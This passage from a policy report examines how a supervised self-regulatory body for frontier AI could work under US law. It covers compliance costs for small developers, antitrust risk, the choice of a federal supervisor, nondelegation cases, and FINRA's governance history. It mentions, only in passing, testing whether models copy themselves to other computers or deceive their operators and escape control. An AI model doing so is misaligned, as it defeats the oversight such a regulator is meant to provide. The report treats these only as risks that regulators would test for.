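The first premise fits some plans better than others. SAFA's three founders would write its rules, which is why some in the industry fear for open-source developers. Under Thomas's statute, engineers on loan from the members would help draft rules, but a board with an independent majority and then the supervisor would have to approve them. The members may also disagree with each other. Scripps News reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN there was "no consensus among them" on standards. Even so, rivals could still agree on a rule that mainly hurts outsiders, so the law should forbid such rules outright. The Exchange Act already bars FINRA from burdening competition more than the Act's purposes require.

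The second premise is largely correct, because a developer needs roughly the same specialists and tests for a model with a million users as for one with a billion. Thomas answers the third premise by saying that any cost of taking part would "pale beside frontier-scale compute".

An illustrative calculation shows where that reply works. Suppose compliance costs $15 million a year, with $10 million for ten specialists and $5 million for tests and audits. The $1 million per specialist is Thomas's benchmark for good AI engineers. The training costs lower than the incumbent's are based on the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 FLOPs.

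| Developer | Training cost in a year | Compliance as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | $10 billion | 0.15% |
| Start-up that trains one model with 10^26 FLOPs | $140 million | 11% |
| Small company that reaches frontier scores with 10^25 FLOPs | $14 million | 107% |
| Firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model | $1 million | 1,500% |

The $15 million is a guess, but halving it would not change the pattern. Thomas is right about the incumbent, and a start-up that can raise $140 million for a training run can probably raise another $15 million. The small company, however, would spend more on compliance than on training. A compute threshold of 10^26 would exempt it, so Thomas's reply is sound while that threshold is in place. The reply would no longer be sound once the supervisor switched to a capability test, as Thomas and Google both intend, because the test would cover the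 small company.

Review delays can also cost developers money. While a new model spends 30 days in review, an incumbent can keep selling its old one, but a start-up with no other product and monthly costs of $10 million loses $10 million. That loss comes on top of the assumed compliance bill and equals two thirds of it.

Congress could reduce both the expense and the delay by having the SRO pay for the tests out of the levy on computing power that Thomas proposes, and review a company's first model ahead of others in the queue. If that left the small company with $1 million of its own costs, its share would fall to about 7%. An open-source project with no revenue would still struggle, which is a good reason to test open-weight models at public expense, whoever made them.

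### Antitrust

Competitors who agree on safety rules also risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

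An agreement to share research on testing for deception would almost certainly fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to develop models more slowly looks more like a limit on output. Amodei's September essay suggested coordinating on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI, both of which come close to limiting output. Good intentions may not protect such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

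Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the chief executives made an illegal deal on 12 September, when they publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Several executives praising an essay on the same day is weak evidence of a deal. The talks on a standards body may interest the plaintiffs more, since OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

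US antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, but stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He has some influence in the administration as a vice chair of its super intelligence task force. The FTC is also investigating several AI companies.

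Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing cyber-threat information to account for AI. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer that had a concern, and said in mid-September that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

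Two former officials who served under Biden also saw no need for one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. It also quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, as saying that existing laws cover dangerous products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

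The officials are probably right about most of what a testing body would do. Under the existing 2014 guidance, companies can usually share technical details of threats, and according to Mondaq, the same approach could cover model vulnerabilities and incident reports. The approach is less likely to cover release dates or the pace of development. Guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and antitrust law lets them claim three times their losses.

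A supervised SRO has better protection from antitrust claims, but that protection is not automatic. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law when it made its members cut their private wires to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions, which would have been plain price-fixing in most industries, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates and the SEC had used it. An exchange's immunity therefore depended on whether a government agency actually supervised the conduct.

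Under the antitrust exception that Thomas proposes, members would not have to rely on the courts for protection. The exception could cover only rules the supervisor has approved, so members who used a safety meeting to discuss prices would still be liable. SAFA, as planned, would have no such protection. Its founders could safely publish a common test and let each company decide what to do with the result, but a promise by all three to hold back any model that failed would be much harder to defend in court.

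## Choosing the supervisor and giving the body lawful power

A private body can give AI developers binding orders only if a government agency has real control over it. According to Thomas, this agency, the supervisor, would have to approve the body's rules or send them back, hear appeals against its decisions, approve its budget and inspect it. The supervisor could also penalise a developer directly.

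Thomas worries that an SRO without outside pressure would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. He would therefore combine FERC's power to demand a standard from NERC with the SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules. For example, the supervisor might ask in January for a test of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, with a deadline of 1 June. If the SRO missed the deadline or proposed a weak test, the supervisor would write the test itself. Thomas expects developers to respond on time because they would rather draft the rules themselves.

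### The candidates

The table compares the three main candidates as they stand today.

| Task | SEC | Regulator built from CAISI | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve rules | Does this routinely, but cannot judge a cyber or biology test | Can judge the tests, but has never approved a binding rule | Would have to learn both |
| Hear appeals | Long experience | None | None |
| Approve the budget | Does this for the PCAOB | No experience, but knows what testing involves | No experience |
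| Act when the body does not | Has investigators and lawyers, but no model testers | Has model testers, but no enforcement staff | Has neither at first |
| Start work | Probably soonest | After a split from its parent institute | Perhaps years later |

The SEC, which the Bessent plan reportedly names as supervisor, has overseen private regulators since 1934. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the experts and security clearances to evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. The SEC could borrow testers from CAISI, but then it would only be signing off on CAISI's judgement.

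The SEC has also been taking work back from the private regulators it oversees. In November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, the national database of stock and options trades, from the exchanges and FINRA (SEC, 2026). The SEC's chairman cited cost overruns and problems with funding and governance. These complaints may well be justified, but an AI body under the SEC might likewise lose its initial independence.

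Thomas would build the supervisor from part of CAISI. The staff who test frontier models and coordinate with other agencies would move out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology but stay in the Commerce Department. CAISI's work on standards, international coordination and foreign adversaries would remain at the institute.

Commerce has two drawbacks as supervisor. It traditionally promotes American business, as Thomas admits. It also runs the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market, so it could clear a model and then withdraw it under a different law. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring new evidence before the department uses export controls against a model that the body has cleared.

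A new agency would have no inherited habits or loyalties, but Thomas thinks it would be the hardest option to get through Congress. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed one called the National AI Charter Authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it would charter AI companies worth less than $1 billion and manage federal testing, while larger companies would need a charter from Congress itself. The authority would regulate directly rather than supervise a private body, and Jayapal has published only a framework so far.

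Thomas also rules out the Treasury and Energy departments, the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission, mostly because their expertise or culture does not fit. The Cato Institute would divide supervision among several agencies. It proposes several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking and the health department for biological risks. CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum level of testing. Under this plan, one general-purpose model could need clearance from several bodies, and no existing agency specialises in models that deceive their operators or escape their control.

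CAISI looks like the best starting point of the three because procedures are easier to acquire than expertise. Congress can copy the SEC's deadlines and appeal rules into a new statute, but a team of virologists has to be recruited.

### Why an independent agency is no longer an option

Congress used to protect some regulators from the White House by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that option for agencies that regulate private companies. The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued because the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

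The Court ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

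The ruling left open whether the Federal Reserve's leaders may keep their protection, because central banking has a separate history going back to the First Bank of the United States. An AI regulator has no such history. The Court also accepted that an agency with no executive power may not have to answer to the president in this way. CAISI in its present advisory role might qualify, but a supervisor that approved binding rules would not.

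Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another. Independence would have to come from the SRO's private board, whose members the president could not remove.

This is only partly convincing. A private board would protect the people who write the tests and inspect the developers, since no president could fire a governor over an awkward result. But the supervisor would make the final decisions on rules and penalties, and the president could dismiss its head. If the body blocked a model from a company close to the White House because the model gave useful help with nerve agents, the supervisor could lift the block the same day. The main restraint would be a duty to give reasons that a court could review. Thomas would require this for the supervisor's rulemaking, and Congress could extend it to the supervisor's other decisions.

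The industry could also weaken the board's independence. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board. The public majority dates from the SEC's 1996 price-collusion case. To preserve an AI body's independent majority, Congress would have to write it into the statute.

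### When a private body may use government power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may not wield government power without real government control. The doctrine comes from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a case about a 1935 law that let the producers of two thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum hours with representatives of a majority of the miners. Every other producer then had to comply. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement because it let some companies regulate their competitors.

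Congress tried again in 1937, this time letting boards of coal producers propose minimum prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission and the commission set the prices. Supervised SROs still rely on this distinction. If Congress made SAFA's rules binding on every developer without giving an agency power over those rules, SAFA would be in much the same position as the coal producers of 1935.

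Courts have considered how much control the agency needs in cases about horse racing. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces national rules on doping and track safety under the FTC. At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and could not edit it. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in November 2022 that this gave the private body too much power. Within weeks, Congress allowed the FTC to change the rules, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

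The courts then split over enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but objected that the racing authority chose whom to investigate and charge, while the FTC reviewed only the penalties at the end. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought the FTC had enough control because it could write rules limiting how the authority enforced the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' decisions and told both courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in which it had just ruled that a private company could help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency made the final decisions.

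Thomas accepts that an AI supervisor may need the power to edit the body's rules. He would limit edits to subjects listed in the statute and let courts settle disputes, to stop a political appointee from taking over the drafting. FERC can send NERC's standards back but cannot edit them, so copying that arrangement would be riskier. Congress could also let the supervisor write rules on how the body inspects and penalises developers, the power that satisfied two of the three appeals courts.

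### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of misusing customers' money and charging unreasonable fees. In 2022, a FINRA hearing panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop the conduct in the meantime. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, enforcement staff alleged that it was disobeying the order to stop and opened an expedited case to expel it immediately. Alpine sued to stop that case.

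The district court refused, holding that FINRA does not violate the doctrine because the SEC can review all its decisions, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed part of that ruling on 22 November 2024 in an opinion by Judge Millett.

The SEC would have reviewed an expulsion only after it took effect. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, explains that the court treated immediate expulsion differently from other penalties because it forces the firm to close, which a later SEC decision cannot undo. The three judges agreed that FINRA should not expel Alpine before an SEC review, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). On the rest, they split two to one, with the majority letting FINRA continue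 its case and Judge Walker willing to go further against FINRA.

The ruling was only a preliminary finding that Alpine would probably win on this point, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that the court did not reach Alpine's main constitutional challenges. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to take these up. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) replied that Alpine had already obtained relief and was raising arguments that the appeals court had either not decided or found forfeited. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

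*Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports another challenge from October 2026, in which a broker penalised by FINRA asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own disciplinary process. A ruling against FINRA would matter more for an AI body than *Alpine* does, because regulators impose fines routinely but rarely expel members.

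### Are the body's governors federal officers?

Litigants often combine the nondelegation argument with a claim that the private body is really part of the government. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), a broker argued that FINRA is either part of the government, in which case its leaders must be properly appointed and removable by the president, or private, in which case it has too much power.

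The PCAOB is on the government side of that line. The SEC appoints its members, and both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could remove members only for good cause, and everyone assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause too. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and let the rest of the law stand. The SEC can therefore replace members at will, as it did with most of the board in January 2026.

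In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the national passenger railway, the Court held that a corporation counts as part of the government if Congress creates it by special law for public purposes and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The body Thomas proposes would probably count as private, because his supervisor could veto candidates for the board but not choose them. If the supervisor appointed the board, it would satisfy the rules on appointments, but an administration could replace the board at any time.

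Morgan (2026) makes the most direct attack on an AI body, using the government side of the dilemma. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, Morgan argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise real executive authority to take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation. Nobody at FINRA has gone through such a process, although its staff examine firms, enforce federal law and write rules. Morgan concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized", and the foundation has made the same argument in a pending challenge, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

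The district court in *Alpine* answered that the clause does not apply to FINRA's staff because FINRA is a private entity. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim against the racing authority in 2024 because the government did not appoint the authority's directors, but the Supreme Court later set that decision aside. In its 2025 brief, FINRA also describes private regulation of the securities trade as a centuries-old tradition, a defence that an AI body could not use.

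Courts have so far mostly sided with FINRA on appointments, but *Slaughter* strengthens its opponents' case. The Supreme Court wrote there that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. FINRA does something very similar, although the ruling was about a government agency and did not decide the status of private bodies. Congress could avoid most of the risk by having the private staff test and recommend while the supervisor's officials issued every binding order. This would remove most of the basis for Morgan's objection, but the body would be slower and the administration would have more influence over each decision.

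### A blocked model

Suppose Congress has made review compulsory, and the private body forbids the release of a new model because it finds that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. If the developer sues, the result would depend largely on when the supervisor reviews the decision. No court has ruled on such a case, so the table gives the most likely outcomes under existing precedents.

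| What the body does | Supervisor reviews first | Supervisor reviews afterwards | Supervisor never reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests a model and publishes advice | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Makes a new test compulsory | Lawful | Doubtful | Unlawful |
| Fines a developer | Lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| Holds one release for a few days | Lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| Blocks a model indefinitely | Lawful | Doubtful | Unlawful |
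| Expels a developer from the market | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |

If the supervisor never reviewed the block, the developer would almost certainly win under *Carter Coal*. A right to sue in court would probably not save the law, because the doctrine requires a government agency to control the private body. If the body were voluntary and the developer had promised by contract to hold back any model that failed, no government power would be involved, though antitrust law might apply.

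Review afterwards is the hardest case. The body would argue that a blocked model differs from an expelled broker, because the company stays open and can release the model later if it wins its appeal. That argument is strong against a large developer with other products. But a start-up with no other product and costs of $10 million a month would lose about $5 million in two weeks and $60 million in six months. A win might also come too late to be worth much. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a model held back for six months during an appeal could lose most of its lead.

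With review beforehand, the body would send its findings to the supervisor, which would issue the order itself. The developer could still sue, but it would have to argue that the supervisor had misread the evidence or ignored the statute. This is the safest arrangement, and it could add little delay if the supervisor saw test results as they came in.

A sensible compromise would let the body impose a short hold, perhaps ten working days, that lapsed unless the supervisor confirmed it. The government would then control any long block, and the model would stay off the market while officials reviewed the evidence. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for agency review and raises the possibility of releasing a model with interim safeguards during an appeal. For a closed model, that might mean a limited release like OpenAI's preview of Sol to about 20 partners. Interim release could not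 work for open weights, because nobody can recall them if the developer loses the appeal.

If a rule forbids release until the body clears a model, the body could block the model by never finishing its tests, and the supervisor would have no decision to review. Congress should therefore require that cases go to the supervisor automatically once a deadline passes.

The Cato Institute objects more broadly that "the constitutional cure threatens the underlying justification" for a private regulator. The more a government agency has to approve, the slower the private body can act. Thomas, for example, argues that industry can write rules faster than a government agency, but under his plan the supervisor would have to approve every new rule before it took effect. Congress might reduce the delay by having the supervisor approve a general standard in advance, such as a limit on how much a model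 may help a novice make a pathogen. The body could then change the test questions used to measure that help without waiting for approval, but it would still need approval to change the limit.

A developer might also invoke free speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government unlawfully restrained it by requiring a license to export it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent. The argument would be weaker for model weights, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody reads weights that way. It would probably be strongest for a researcher who wanted to publish a model without selling it.

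### What needs an act of Congress

Only Congress can require every frontier developer to join a private body, make its rules binding and give it a role in blocking releases. Thomas's plan would also need a statute to turn CAISI into a regulator and to charge computing companies for the body's costs. Putting the SEC in charge would still require legislation, because the Exchange Act lets the SEC register associations of securities dealers, not AI testing bodies.

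Thomas suggests that the president could, without a new law, sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The president would first have to find a possible threat to national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. Companies that joined would have a defence against antitrust suits over anything they did under the agreement. This protection would last five years unless the government renewed the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the Act would not oblige any developer to join, and Meta has said that it prefers to manage its own safety.

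The government could also refuse to buy AI from developers that did not follow standards approved by CAISI. *Slaughter* and the nondelegation cases would pose little difficulty, because the government would be acting as a customer. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that private self-regulation will be a primary form of US AI governance in the near term, and says that benchmarks tied to government purchases are one way to reinforce it. Congress could write the standards into law later.

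Events in 2026 suggest that this pressure is limited. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but the company still launched its most powerful models in June. A threat to stop buying would have more effect on a developer that depended on defence contracts. However, a later president could withdraw the condition at any time.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 shows the same limits. It directed the Treasury secretary to set up a clearinghouse for AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, but could only invite them to take part. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told Bessent, the Treasury secretary, that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order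 struck a good balance between innovation and safety.

Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve, both of which work under detailed statutes. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

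Trahan is rewriting her AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models. The bill's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants Congress to go further and give the government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

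The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republican senators would have to support a statute of this kind. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 members of the House.

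## Composing the board and paying for the body

Critics of an industry-funded regulator expect the industry to capture it through money, knowledge and careers. The members pay for the body, so its managers hesitate to adopt rules that might lead members to withhold fees or lobby against it. The members employ most of the people who understand the technology, so the body depends on them to judge which tests are practical. Its staff may hope to work for a member later, which gives them a reason to avoid offending members. If all this is true, the rules will drift towards what the members can easily meet, even if everyone means well.

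Thomas answers that developers want their rivals inspected. This is probably true when one developer would fail a test that the others would pass. But if a test would delay all members' releases equally, every member gains if the body fails to adopt it. Capture is therefore most likely when a rule would burden every member, as in the case that brought independent governors onto FINRA's board.

### The 1996 case against the NASD

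In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. Each dealer quoted a price at which it would buy a stock and a higher price at which it would sell. Prices usually moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. The inside spread is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price quoted by any dealer. The SEC explained in its report on the case that small customers usually had to trade at those two prices, so the spread cost them money and earned the dealers a profit.

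A dealer generally filled its own customers' orders at the best prices on the screen, even when a competitor had quoted those prices. A dealer who narrowed the spread therefore reduced every dealer's profits and might win few extra orders.

The dealers kept spreads wide with an unwritten rule. According to the Justice Department's antitrust complaint, summarised in the Federal Register, a dealer whose own two prices were at least 75 cents apart had to quote in even eighths (multiples of 25 cents). When all the dealers in a stock did this, the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would then lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of 12.5 cents.

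Before May 1994, dealers followed this convention in more than 3,200 stocks, over 80% of the American stocks in Nasdaq's main tier. They made harassing phone calls to dealers who broke it and sometimes refused to trade with them. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect the public quotes, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. This is strong evidence that the convention, not the nature of the stocks, kept the spreads wide. The Justice Department found no sign of an explicit agreement among all the dealers but still treated the convention as price-fixing.

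The NASD had known about the convention for years. At a meeting of its Trading Committee in June 1990, one member called it an "ethic", and two others said anyone who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls. The committee left the matter to a traders' association. In June 1992 a senior NASD executive recommended protecting dealers who competed on price from harassment, but the NASD did not investigate. When the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz suggested in 1994 that the dealers were tacitly colluding, the NASD denied it and set out to discredit their study with research of its own. One of its contracts with an outside economist let it pay $1,000 to block publication.

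Dealers could count on this tolerance because they ran much of the organisation. Member firms held a majority on its board until 1996. Committees of members decided which disciplinary cases to bring, judged those cases and admitted new firms. Market makers, the dealers who quoted prices, dominated the committee that developed trading rules.

The NASD enforced its rules unevenly as a result. The dealers disliked certain brokers who used a system that automatically executed small orders at the dealers' quoted prices. The NASD singled these brokers out for special examinations and listed a phone number for reporting them. Yet from 1991 to 1994 it brought only six formal cases against the larger firms for refusing to trade at prices they had quoted. It brought 13 in 1995, after it learned that the SEC was concerned. It also delayed some membership applications and imposed requirements on applicants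 that were not in its rules.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Proceedings, Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions* (1996) censured the NASD on 8 August 1996. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the misconduct but accepted 14 undertakings. The SEC sought no fine because the NASD had committed $100 million to better surveillance and more staff. Four of the undertakings changed who controlled the organisation:

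- Independent public and non-industry members would hold at least half the seats on the board and on several important committees.
- The staff alone would decide what to investigate and prosecute, and which firms to admit.
- Professional hearing officers, all of them lawyers, would preside over disciplinary cases.
- Internal auditors would report to a committee with a public chair and a majority from outside the industry.

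By then the NASD had given non-industry members a majority on its main board, after a review led by former senator Warren Rudman.

The dealers' power came mostly from their seats on boards and committees, much less from the fees they paid or the jobs they could offer. An independent majority on the board was therefore a sensible remedy, but taking prosecutions away from the members mattered at least as much. An AI body that copied FINRA's board but let developers' engineers choose which models to investigate would have adopted only the first of these reforms.

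### FINRA asks for an industry majority

FINRA wants to end the public majority on its board. It filed the proposal on 2 November 2026, and the SEC issued a notice eight days later, according to Bureaucracy Times. The board would shrink from 16–25 members to 13–20, including the chief executive, and industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. Excluding the chief executive's seat, public governors would hold between 41.7% (five of twelve) and 47.4% (nine of nineteen) of the seats. Both shares are below the half that the 1996 order requires, so FINRA has applied separately for relief from that undertaking.

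The industry could also have majorities on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

FINRA says the change would make the board more efficient, involve firms of more sizes and types, and make better use of industry expertise. Its fact sheet, *Modernizing FINRA's Governance Structure*, argues that the NASD's sale of Nasdaq removed some of the conflicts behind the 1996 case. It also says that professional staff control enforcement decisions, that members take no part in certain adjudications, and that the SEC still oversees everything.

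The argument about Nasdaq has some force, because the NASD treated wide spreads as a commercial problem in its competition with the New York Stock Exchange, and FINRA no longer owns a market to protect. But brokers still prefer lenient rules. The proposal is weakest on nominations. FINRA's board appoints the public governors from candidates that the nominating committee puts forward. If the industry had a majority on both the board and the committee, it could choose the public governors who are supposed to restrain it.

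Critics doubted FINRA's independence long before this filing. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. In PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, lawyers who represent investors argued that the industry had substantial control even when the board had 13 public governors and 10 from the industry. Financial Advisor quoted FINRA spokeswoman Michelle Ong's reply that every governor must serve "in an unbiased and objective manner". If governors always did so, it would matter little which group had the majority, and FINRA would have less reason to change the majority.

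The SEC's first deadline, counting from the notice, is 25 December, and a final decision could take until July 2027. The AI proposals rely on FINRA's public majority, which FINRA is trying to drop. Thomas cites FINRA's 12 public and 10 industry governors as a precedent for the board he proposes, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the public majority as FINRA's answer to conflicts of interest. If the SEC approves the change, developers could cite FINRA as a precedent for controlling the AI body's board.

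Supporters of an independent majority would then have to defend it on its merits, which they can do because industry governors might be more united at an AI body than they are at FINRA. FINRA's come from a pool of more than 3,000 firms, and a small brokerage and a Wall Street bank often want different things. An AI body's might come from six companies, most of which have the same reasons to want faster releases.

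### How many votes the industry needs

The table shows how many independent governors' votes the industry governors need to win, assuming that all governors attend, a simple majority decides, and the industry governors vote together. The last row is a hypothetical AI board that follows Thomas's advice on proportions.

| Board | Chief executive does not vote | Votes with the industry | Votes against it |
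|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA now: 12 public, 10 industry | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| FINRA's proposal, smallest board: 5 public, 7 industry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FINRA's proposal, largest board: 9 public, 10 industry | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI body: 8 independent, 6 industry | 2 | 1 | 2 |

FINRA's public governors can now win a vote on their own, by 12 to 11, even if the chief executive sides with the industry. Under the proposal, public members would always need votes from outside their group. At FINRA, the industry could still win by 10 votes to 9 if three public governors missed a meeting and the chief executive did not vote.

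Thomas suggests that independents outnumber industry members by two or three seats. If the chief executive has no vote, industry members would need the support of two independents to win a majority in either case. With a margin of four seats, they would need three.

The same lead in independent seats also protects a small board better than a large one. Suppose each independent governor has a one-in-five chance of siding with the industry on some question, whatever the others do. On a board with 12 independent and 10 industry governors, the chance that at least two side with the industry, enough to give it a majority, is about 73%. With six independent and four industry governors, it is about 34%. Real governors influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a large board probably needs a larger lead.

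### Elected seats or one per company

Thomas prefers joint elections for the industry seats because a governor who answers to several companies is less able to push a rule that helps only one. Giving each company its own seat would also make the board unwieldy. With twelve developers, and independent members outnumbering industry members by two, the board would have 26 members, more than FINRA's current maximum. He accepts that the founding companies may each insist on a seat at first, in which case the statute should require elections once membership passes a set number.

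Members can have unequal voices even when they elect governors. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), small firms (up to 150 registered persons) elect three industry governors, mid-size firms elect one and large firms elect three. The board appoints the other three. Small firms therefore elect only three of the ten industry governors, though they make up nearly nine tenths of the membership. FINRA divides the seats by firm size because otherwise large firms would have most of the influence, or small firms could outvote everyone else.

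In a body with six developers and four industry seats, four companies voting together could win all four. Congress could prevent this with cumulative voting, in which each developer has four votes and may give them all to one candidate. Any two developers combining their votes would be sure of one seat. This would also limit what Thomas calls cross-ownership voting blocs, in which a developer votes with a company that owns part of it. Google, for instance, has invested in Anthropic.

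### Finding independent governors

To ensure independence, FINRA requires that its public governors have no material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulator. That test would be harder to apply in frontier AI. A professor whose laboratory gets free computing time from a developer has an obvious interest in keeping it, and a hospital executive whose employer depends on one company's model may have a similar interest. A body that excluded everyone with such ties would struggle to find governors who know the subject. It could instead publish the ties, exclude anyone with a large one, and bar governors with smaller ties from voting on the companies involved.

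Public governors can also acquire new conflicts of interest over time, and the board can move away from the public's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues call this "composition drift". Checking each governor's ties every year would catch some of it. FINRA's proposal for nine years of service would give governors more experience but also more time to grow close to the industry.

Hassabis wants winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, on the board. Thomas thinks judgement, political skill and experience of challenging executives matter more, since the staff would write the rules and the board would only approve them. He is mostly right, but if nobody on the board could question a test result, the board would have to accept the staff's reading of it. One or two technical experts among the eight independent members should be enough.

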